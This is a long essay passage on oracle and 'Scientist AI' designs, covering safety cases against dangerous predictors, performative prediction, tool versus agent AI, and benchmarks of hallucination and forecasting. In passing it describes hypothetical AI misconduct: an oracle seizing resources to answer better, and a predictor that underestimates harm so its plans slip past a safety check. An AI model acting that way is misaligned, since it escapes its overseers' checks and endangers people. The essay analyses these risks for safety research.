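Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligent oracle would need goals even if all it did was answer questions. Even replying "7:30" when asked the time depends on a brain that evolved to solve problems and on a watch that the person chose, bought and remembered to look at, though the person does not seem to be pursuing anything. A superintelligence would have to do far more of this hidden work, since it must decide what to think about, what to learn and which of countless possible replies to give. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky warns that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening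 even if it only "wants to answer questions". For example, it might try to turn everything around it into computers because more computers would help it answer correctly.

The argument shows that finding a correct answer requires a search, but not that the search must extend to the outside world. A program that fits a line to points on a graph may try millions of lines, but it never moves a point to improve the fit. The danger arises if the program can move the points, or if its training rewarded it for results that it could influence. Whether an oracle can be free of goals therefore depends largely on how people train it.

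### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most developed design for such a system, Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects, and gives each theory a probability. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability that Y is true by averaging over the theories.

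Suppose the world model contains two theories about a baker. The first, with a probability of 70%, is that the baker's prices follow the price of wheat, so bread has a 90% chance of going up when wheat does. The second, with a probability of 30%, is that they follow the rent, so the chance is 20%. When wheat goes up, the inference machine should calculate the chance that bread goes up as 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. If the price of bread then stays the same, the probability of the wheat theory falls to about 23%, and the chance that bread goes up the next time wheat does falls to about 36%. With thousands of competing theories, nobody could do this calculation exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates.

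Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways of affecting the world. A completely paralysed person may be brilliant but has no affordances. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has no goal if it only fits the data, but it would have a preference if its makers set it to count every cat twice.

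Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, no goals and few ways to act on the world. Its only output is a probability, and each question has exactly one correct probability given the data and starting assumptions. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effects. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, and its training changes only its own parameters, to fit a fixed set of data. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, but reducing the uncertainty those probabilities express would still require more data.

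Human writing poses a separate problem, because a system that learns to continue it may also learn to imitate the writers' drives. Scientist AI's training data would therefore record that someone wrote X, which they might have done because X is true or because they were lying, joking or mistaken. When a user asks whether X is true, the system should estimate whether it is, not what a person would probably say about it.

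### The safety case of 2026

The main progress since then is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The central condition is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward a predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Developers may not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, but they can add those results to the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.

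The proof concerns predictors that help to cause serious harm when a safety check screens their answers. The check uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a harmful plan would survive only if the predictor underestimated the danger again and again. Among all the predictors that do about equally well on the training objective, let R be the largest fraction that are dangerous before training. Let C be the most that training could multiply this fraction. Then

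probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability of training a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The inequality is simple, but it is hard to show that R is tiny. If a plan needed 20 checks to fail, and each failed independently one time in ten, all 20 would fail once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. But errors in a neural network may share a cause, which would make them much more likely to occur together.

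LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. It also measures danger by what can be foreseen from the data, so even a perfectly honest predictor will miss a hazard that nothing in the data reveals. The step that separates facts from claims has a list of requirements but no finished method yet.

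Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a monitor that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power for training and testing the main components (LawZero, 2026).

### A forecast that changes the result

Even an oracle with no goals can affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose it publishes a probability p that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The forecast frightens some of them, so the actual probability of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be wrong, because the actual chances would be 18% and 82%. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so p must be 0.5.

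A correct forecast must exist here if the actual probability changes smoothly as the forecast p rises. When p is 0, the actual probability can't be lower than the forecast, and when p is 1, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some value of p. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this argument to two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. They were responding to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 worry that public economic forecasts might defeat themselves.

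An oracle may have no correct yes-or-no answer to give if people react to what it says. Suppose the question is "Will the bar be crowded tonight?" and the regulars all dislike crowds. If the oracle answers "yes", they stay at home and the bar is empty, but if it answers "no", they all come and the bar is crowded. A probability forecast can fail in the same way if people's behavior changes abruptly at some threshold. For example, if the bar has a 90% chance of being crowded when the forecast is below 50%, and a 10% chance when the forecast is 50% or more, no forecast can match the actual chance.

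Perdomo shows that an oracle can get around this by choosing its forecast partly at random. If it announces 49% on half the evenings and 50% on the others, the bar will be crowded on about half of all evenings, close to the average forecast. Anyone who compared the 49% evenings with the 50% evenings would detect this, so the guarantee holds only for a chosen set of tests. Perdomo also proves that a system can learn such forecasts efficiently by publishing them and observing what happens. A sealed system could not do this, though its stored data might describe how people had reacted to similar forecasts.

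### Correct and still undesirable

A correct forecast may be a bad one to publish. In the bank example, the only correct forecast makes a run five times as likely as a forecast of zero would. It also gets the worst possible Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

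| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The extreme forecasts score best because they make the outcome easier to predict. A system trained to improve its score on real events could therefore learn to forecast a bank run with certainty, making one 90% likely, without any wish to harm the bank. Consequence invariance rules out this kind of reward.

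*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and several co-authors, founded the modern theory of such effects. A forecast is *performatively stable* if it is the best forecast for the situation it creates, as 50% is here. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better once each has had its own effect, as with 0% and 100%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the process as a cycle in which people fit a model and its release then changes the data.

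The cycle can move a forecast far from its starting point without anyone intending it. If the bank's forecasters start at 10%, observe a rate of 18%, publish that as their next forecast, and keep repeating the process, their forecasts rise to 24%, then 30%, and approach 50%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods settles at stable forecasts in this way. In the bank example, forecasters using such methods would become more accurate in one sense at every step while the bank became less safe.

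In the hardest case, more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 50%, leaving the chance of a run at 5%, but panic at anything higher, which raises it to 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be correct once published. Whoever chooses between them decides whether a run is likely, and more evidence about depositors would not help them choose.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Scientist AI could describe an imaginary world in which nobody sees its forecast. That avoids the choice between forecasts, but it doesn't tell depositors what will happen once they see the forecast. In the 2026 safety case, the predictor instead estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would come true if announced, using rules that people have written and can inspect. If there are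 none, it picks the forecast that would be closest to correct. The program's choice still affects what happens to the bank.

### Advice that reaches both sides

An answer can also change outcomes without changing the fact it reports. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two players who each search one of two places for treasure and split it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the oracle tells only one player where the treasure is, that player expects three-quarters. If it tells both publicly, both go there and each gets half, which is no better than having no advice.

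Mattsson and colleagues also prove that in a large class of contests, anyone who learns the defender's best strategy can easily compute the attacker's. An oracle that cannot tell who is asking therefore can't give defenders all the help they need without also helping attackers. The result assumes that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which is rarely true outside games. In some of the games they study, revealing only part of the information helps the defender alone, so an oracle may do better by leaving some of it out, though the oracle or someone else would then have to decide which side to help.

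### When everyone else adapts

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a deeper problem, which could remain even if an oracle used live data to watch people's reactions and correct itself. Developers usually train an AI system as if other people were part of an environment that would stay the same after its release. Once it is released, people, institutions and other AI systems adjust to it, and the patterns it learned stop holding. The more heavily it relies on a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour. The paper calls this *self-undermining*. In the extreme case, a superintelligence could predict everything except how the world would respond to its release.

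AI agents can cause harm by acting, as when rival booking systems reserve tables nobody will use until fully booked restaurants stand empty. An oracle, which only answers questions, can cause problems too. Suppose an AI system examines medical scans and only reports what it sees. Junior radiologists might learn their trade from its reports, while senior ones lose practice and start to miss what the system misses. If doctors confirm its findings and developers train the next version on those confirmations, the system will have a constant supply of fresh data, but more and more of that data will reflect its own earlier findings. A hospital could avoid this by having some doctors read scans without the system's help, though they would work more slowly.

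Trivedi and colleagues warn of a tendency but do not establish how strong it is. They expect the usual methods to keep working in narrow fields, and they accept that people may hardly react to a weak system. Forecasts do not affect the weather. But a superintelligent oracle would be one of the main new influences on prices, elections and crime, and records from before its release would contain little about how people behave when they can consult one.

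### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that people could build advanced AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action best serves a purpose and show its reasoning, and the user would decide whether to act. Karnofsky thought that most software already worked this way and that writers on AI risk had neglected the possibility.

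The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. A person who must read and approve each recommendation costs money and slows the work, so competitors will let the software act directly. Branwen also argued that a system that can choose what to read, which calculations to run and what to try next will learn faster than one that waits for whatever data arrive. If so, an agent would eventually give better answers than a tool, even to people who wanted only answers.

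Turning a tool into an agent takes little work. In the last section, a user relayed messages between a sealed system and the world. A short program can take that user's place by prompting the system for the next action, carrying it out, reporting the result and repeating. Bengio and colleagues list this as one way someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. They also say that commercial and military competition pushes developers towards more autonomous systems.

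But they disagree with Gwern's claim about learning. A predictor can estimate how much each possible observation would reduce its uncertainty, and people or a simple program can then collect the most useful ones. Whether this still counts as a tool depends on how much the program is allowed to do, since running a medical trial changes patients' lives while looking up a price changes almost nothing. LawZero's design leaves even searches to separate code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar division in a system that acts as a whole, although its predictor has no goals. The surrounding program might propose installing a software patch, for example, and the predictor would estimate what would follow.

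By 2026 agents had spread even to scientific research. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and repeat the cycle using the results. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that the agent of that name, not to be confused with Bengio's similarly named predictor, carries out research projects from first idea to finished paper. It also reports that one of the agent's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop.

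Developers who could have stopped at tools went on to build agents, which supports Gwern's economic prediction. It is weaker evidence that acting makes a system understand more, because agents and tools usually also differ in their software, data and funding. Many agents also consist of a language model that only produces text and a program that carries out the actions specified in that text. The spread of agents doesn't show that it was inevitable either, because laws or insurance costs could make people prefer tools in risky work.

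### Answers and understanding

Even a tool that always answered correctly might leave its users knowing less than they hoped. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that a solution is only a stand-in for the real goal, which is understanding. For example, mathematicians can rely on the Riemann hypothesis now that Alpöge has released a proof (November 2026), but they may need years to understand that proof.

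An oracle's defenders can reply that users can also ask it to explain its answers. Scientist AI is supposed to give reasons along with its probabilities, and users could ask for more detail about any step. But Bengio and colleagues expect that its quick, intuitive estimates will often be more precise than anything it can explain. They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a stream by eye. A user may therefore have to choose between the most accurate answer and one with reasons a person can check.

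## Tests of models with and without fresh information

In theoretical physics, the best models did nearly as well without web search as with it, because their stored data already contained the laws and most of the methods they needed. Many other questions, however, depend on facts that change. The four views first disagree about how far stored data and reasoning can replace current information, and researchers can test this on today's models by turning off web search.

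Factual quizzes without search show what a model can recall and what it does when it can't recall an answer. Forecasting tests show how much it can work out about events after its knowledge cutoff.

### Facts from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search engine, documents or other tools, and are instructed to answer only if confident. For one question, on the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, the right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. A reply that the tested model would need to check a table counts as no attempt.

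The test's *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not fully correct, including refusals to answer. Suppose a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, 18 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 18/30, or 60%, although only 18% of its replies are wrong.

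The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Leading models differed enormously on it in fall 2026.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

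The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) also reports the rise from 4% to 11% between Google's two models, which came out about two weeks apart.

GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, even though only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.2 therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. Both models give wrong answers to more than half of the questions they don't get right.

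A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the very small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the current list, 8%. How much a model knows and how readily it declines to guess can also change separately. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

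These questions are mostly about older facts. In the first version of the quiz, fewer than 2% concerned facts that first became public in 2025. The models' gaps are therefore largely in older, published knowledge, which a box with better storage could hold. The test is good evidence of how today's models behave when they lack a fact for any reason, but it provides little evidence of what a system loses by being out of date.

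### When to decline

A model with a search engine can check a doubtful memory, but a sealed system has to identify its unreliable answers without consulting any outside source.

How sure it should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and declining scores nothing. If the system's answer has probability P of being right, answering is worth P − k(1 − P) on average, so it should answer only if

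P > k / (1 + k).

Artificial Analysis' net score sets k, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer about the dose of a dangerous drug did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, the threshold would be 90%. Many older tests count only correct answers, which sets k at 0 and makes even a wild guess worth making. Jackson and colleagues repeat an argument by Adam Kalai and co-authors that such tests have taught models to guess. On Jackson and colleagues' own combined score in 2025, a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

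When a user asks the sealed system for today's price of bread, it could reply fluently and confidently with any of the thousands of old prices in its data. To decline, it has to detect that the question concerns a date after its data ends. The "question in a box" picture leaves out the reply "I don't know", which a real sealed system would often need to give.

### Forecasting with the news switched off

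Giving a probability is a middle option between answering and declining. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Its expected score on such events is p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. A calibrated forecaster should therefore do no worse than one who always says 50%, however little it knows.

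The clearest comparison of one system with and without search involves AIA Forecaster, which searches repeatedly while it works on a question. In a live test, its developers found that removing search made its Brier score, where lower is better, 3.6 times as high. With search, it scored 0.100 on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, so the score without search would be about 0.36.

That score is worse than the 0.25 the system would have got by recognising its ignorance and answering 50% every time. At least 0.11 of the 0.26 points it lost therefore came from misplaced confidence, which better reasoning could have removed without new information. The missing news accounts for at most 0.15. The test had only 64 questions, and market questions often depend on events of the past week, so the loss might be smaller elsewhere.

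Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about the news, shows that models' performance declines gradually as their training data ages. Over four years of events, performance dropped by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions opened in the second half of 2024, after the models' training data ended, and were resolved 38 days later on average. For each question, a model read short summaries of 30 news articles and made five separate forecasts, which Lu combined. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135 on the main set of 334 questions. Every model had the news, so the study can't measure how much the news helped.

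Lu concludes that expert forecasters were far ahead, but compares their median score across questions, 0.0225, with the models' average scores. A median and an average can differ greatly. A forecaster who gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, gets nine scores of 0.01 and one of 0.81, so the median is 0.01 but the average is 0.09. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered from the main set, and 0.122 on 41 from the remaining 130. On those 130 questions, o3 averaged 0.138. The samples are small and only partly overlap, so the data don't show whether the experts or the models forecast better.

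### How later information leaks in

Many tests use events that have already happened so that researchers don't have to wait for the results. But the model may then have access to the outcome it is supposed to predict. Its training data may include later material than its developers realize, or a search engine may return an article that was updated after the event or has the wrong date.

Even a small leak of outcomes can substantially improve a forecaster's score. If a forecaster would score 0.15 without leaks, but has seen the outcomes of one question in ten and scores a perfect 0 on those, its average falls to 0.135. That drop of 0.015 is about as much as models improve in a year on ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasting.

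Telling a model to forget what it knows does not solve the problem. The study *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. Lu checked for leaks by collecting the news for the 130 additional questions on the day each one opened. The models did about as well on these as on the main set, for which Lu had gathered the articles afterwards, so there is little sign that later news had helped them.

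Writing the questions first and waiting for the outcomes is safer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, and collected evidence on each from the web in October. They stored the evidence so that other models could forecast from it later, then settled the questions in January 2026. Storing the evidence keeps later news out of the search results, but a model may still have learned that news in training. Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, when some of the questions had already been decided, so its result is sound only if its training data stop early enough.

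### AI forecasters against people

*ForecastBench* (2024), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, also avoids leaks by using only questions about the future. It draws new questions every day from nine sources. About half concern data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

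In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The typical member of the public had fallen to 22nd place, after ranking second only to the superforecasters a year earlier. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017. By July 2026, the institute thought the lead had probably gone (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

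The superforecasters, however, had last made forecasts for the test in 2024. The newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was and adjust the scores. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, but the institute largely accepts the objection.

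Superforecasters raise another objection in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They complain that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where an AI system can win by having more data instead of better judgment. They add that with so many AI systems entering, some will beat the human score by luck.

The market questions are a poor test of judgment for a different reason. Forecasters can see the current market price, and copying it takes no skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the price. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably beat it, after allowing for the number of tests (about 26 of 527 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance). The superforecasters' median was one of the two entries that came closest. If the best people and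 the best machines both end up near the price, their scores will be similar whether or not they are equally good at forecasting. The price is also fresh information, which a sealed system lacks unless the user types it in.

Human forecasters have stayed ahead of bots for longer on Metaculus. From mid-2024 to mid-2025, the site held four quarterly forecasting contests between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. The professionals won by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points on the site's head-to-head scale, though the 9-point win could have been chance.

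In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that in mid-2026 the best AI systems score about 31 on Metaculus's general scale and professional forecasters about 36. The 31 is partly a projection, because Metaculus had scored ordinary models only up to May. Alexander extended their trend to July and added about eight points for forecasting software built around a model, which Metaculus had estimated is worth nine months of progress in the models themselves.

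People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and an AI system came third. But the Cup has only about fifty questions. Lu cites a calculation that, 24% of the time, a perfect forecaster would lose a contest of that length to one whose forecasts contain a good deal of random error. The results fit Alexander's view that the best people and the best bots are now too close to tell apart.

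### Reasoning, data and combination

All these leading systems can look things up, so their rise could come from better reasoning, more or fresher data, or better ways of combining forecasts. A sealed system could also gain from better reasoning, but not from more or fresher data.

To isolate reasoning, one has to hold the evidence fixed. Lu's study and that of Bosse and colleagues both allow this.

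| What changed | What stayed the same | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaced by Gemini 3 Pro | Evidence from the web, collected by GPT-5 | 0.149 → 0.134 |
| GPT-4o mini replaced by GPT-4o | News articles and knowledge cutoff | 0.274 → 0.188 |
| Direct question replaced by a request for a story | The model (o3) and the news articles | 0.135 → 0.199 |

In the story version, Lu asked for a script in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event on the day its outcome becomes known. The same model did much worse with this prompt, even though it had the same news, so its forecasts depended heavily on how it used the information. The first row is a better guide to recent progress. On the questions Bosse and colleagues wrote, 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would score 0.207. GPT-5 improved on that by 0.058, and the newer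 model improved by another 0.015 with the same evidence.

Bosse and colleagues also had a system split each question into smaller ones, which improved its score from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). This gain is harder to classify, because the smaller questions prompted both more research and more thought. Among 39 developers who entered bots in a Metaculus tournament in fall 2025, those who used more news sources tended to do better, but they may also have been more careful in other ways.

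Some of the most striking successes may be due to the number of markets an AI can cover. The founder of one company told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. An AI system can study hundreds of markets a week and bet wherever the price is out of date. A person with equally good judgment about each market couldn't cover them all in time.

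Averaging forecasts that differ helps because the average forecast has a lower squared error than the forecasters do on average. Suppose one forecaster says 90% and another says 50%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while their average forecast of 70% has an error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their errors average 0.53, and the 70% forecast has an error of 0.49. Either way the gain is 0.04, the square of half the difference between the two forecasts.

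A sealed system could average many of its own attempts in this way, which would remove some random error. It would gain less than a crowd, because members of a crowd know different things. One may have read a local newspaper and another may have spoken to the candidate, so combining their forecasts also adds information. A market price combines information in the same way on a larger scale.

A record of a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes is enough to correct its habitual overconfidence, without any fresh news. When Metaculus adjusted its bots' finished forecasts this way, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Models on ForecastBench improve by about as much each year, though the questions differ. A sealed system could make this correction from records in its stored data.

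### How much room is left above the best forecasters

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists whom Alexander quotes, think the best forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because in their view most of the remaining error is irreducible. If they are right, even a superintelligence with live data could improve on the best forecasters only slightly.

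A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football games and films' box office takings. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves has since argued that simple models may already capture most of what anyone can predict.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), putting the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. He argues that 3% is not as small as it looks, because switching from the simple football model to a market improved the forecasts half as much as adding both teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home. He also points out that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

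Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the second point and looked separately at games between a team that had won most of its recent games and one that had lost most of them. Even in those games, the error was 13.0 points for one of the markets and 13.5 for the simple model. This weakens Alexander's objection for football, but such games are still much harder to predict than the easy cases in geopolitics, where a good forecaster can often be 99% sure.

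For geopolitics, Alexander compares forecasters with someone who says 50% every time. The sports markets beat that baseline by 0.04 Brier points, and Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13. This comparison overstates the professionals' skill, because only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in "yes". Someone who said 30% every time, without reading the questions, would score 0.21, a gain of 0.04. The remaining 0.09 comes from actual knowledge of the events and is still more than twice the markets' gain in football.

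Alexander uses three analogies, which he calls anchors, to estimate where the limit might be. The scores are on his reconstruction of the Metaculus scale, where professionals get about 35 and a perfect forecaster would get 100. The last column shows how far the best possible AI would move a market that stands at 50%, on average, if the event happens.

| Anchor | Assumption | Highest score | Market moves from 50% to |
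|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | AI will beat the best people by as much as markets beat simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Top team | AI will beat the top team by as much as the team beats ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess | The best people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from perfect play | 85 | 62% |

The "top team" is Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an exceptional record. Alexander gives it a score of 50, based on the group's own account of its results. That is 15 points ahead of the professionals, and adding another 15 gives 65. But a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic, which would reduce the lead to 5 points and the final figure to 45.

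The chess anchor rests on more guesses. Computers can now give a grandmaster a handicap of about 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this up to three to allow for future progress, and estimates that three pawns are worth three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes that forecasters are also three gaps short of the limit, using the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals as the unit. Three gaps of 15 points would put the limit at 80 counting from the professionals or 95 counting from Samotsvety, and his estimate of 85 falls between the two. If Samotsvety's score is really 40, the limit would be 50 or 55. Chess doesn't show how many gaps there are in forecasting, where chance plays a much larger part.

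Even the scale is approximate, since Alexander says he worked out some of its reference points with "napkin-math", increasingly with help from AI. It is also logarithmic, so 15 points near the top may not represent the same improvement as 15 points lower down. The range from 54% to 62% therefore only illustrates what the limit might look like, and no real evidence supports either end.

The percentages are easier to interpret as Brier scores. Let x be the average probability that a calibrated forecaster gives to events that do happen, on questions where the market says 50%. Its expected Brier score on those questions is

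0.25 − (x − 0.5)/2.

At 54% the score is 0.23, and at 62% it is 0.19. A forecaster could reach 62% by knowing the outcome for certain in 24% of cases and adding nothing to the market in the rest. It could also reach roughly 62% by always saying either 75% or 25% and being right three times out of four. Either forecaster would be very valuable to a trader, but would fall far short of a box that always gives the correct answer.

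The limit probably varies by question. Alexander suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, a sealed system might do well on that question, since it could gain that understanding from stored data. But the outcome may also depend on future wars and laws.

All three anchors concern forecasters who can read the news, and the market's 50% is also current information. A sealed system would not know the market price, and would have to make up for that using its old data before it could improve on the price.

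## Questions that need an experiment

A system that reads today's news can improve its forecasts without acting on the world. Other questions are about what would happen if somebody did something, such as giving a patient a new drug, and the four views also divide over these. If careful reasoning over stored records can answer them, a sealed system loses little. If somebody has to intervene and look at the result, a sealed system can't answer them, and an oracle with live data has to wait until a person does the experiment.

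### Two explanations of the same records

Suppose the hospital records cover 1,000 patients with the same illness. Half of them took a drug, and 100 of those 500 died. Only 25 of the other 500 died. The death rates are 20% with the drug and 5% without it.

One explanation is that the drug kills people. Another is that it does nothing, but doctors gave it to the patients who looked worst at the bedside and never wrote that judgment down. In that case, 20% of the very ill and 5% of the rest would have died with or without the drug. Both explanations predict the same death rates in the records, so a million more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

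An experiment would answer the question. Doctors could toss a coin for each new patient to decide who gets the drug, which would put about the same number of very ill patients in each group.

| Explanation | Deaths in the records (with drug, without) | Deaths in a coin-toss trial (with drug, without) |
|---|---|---|
| The drug kills | 20%, 5% | 20%, 5% |
| Doctors gave it to the sickest | 20%, 5% | 12.5%, 12.5% |

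With 100 patients in each group, someone who blamed the drug whenever the gap exceeded 7.5 percentage points would be right about 95% of the time. The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. The records determine P(death | drug), the death rate among people who happened to take the drug. They don't determine P(death | do(drug)), the death rate if somebody gave it to everyone.

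For example, doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

Records can sometimes replace an experiment, however. If the doctors had written down how ill each patient looked, and had given the drug to some but not all of the very ill, a reader could compare patients who were equally ill. An accident could also help. Suppose the hospital ran out of the drug for a month and nothing else changed. The overall death rate would fall from 12.5% to 5% if the drug kills, and stay at 12.5% if it does nothing. A sealed system that noticed the shortage in the records could answer the question without a trial. Scientists established that smoking causes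 lung cancer without assigning people at random to smoke. The box may also hold reports of thousands of earlier trials. Being sealed is a handicap mainly for interventions that nobody has tried and whose effects no accident has shown.

### What a medical test adds

Suppose a patient's record fits two diseases equally well. Even a perfect reasoner who has only the record will be right just half the time. A blood test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever disease the patient has, raises the best possible accuracy to 90%.

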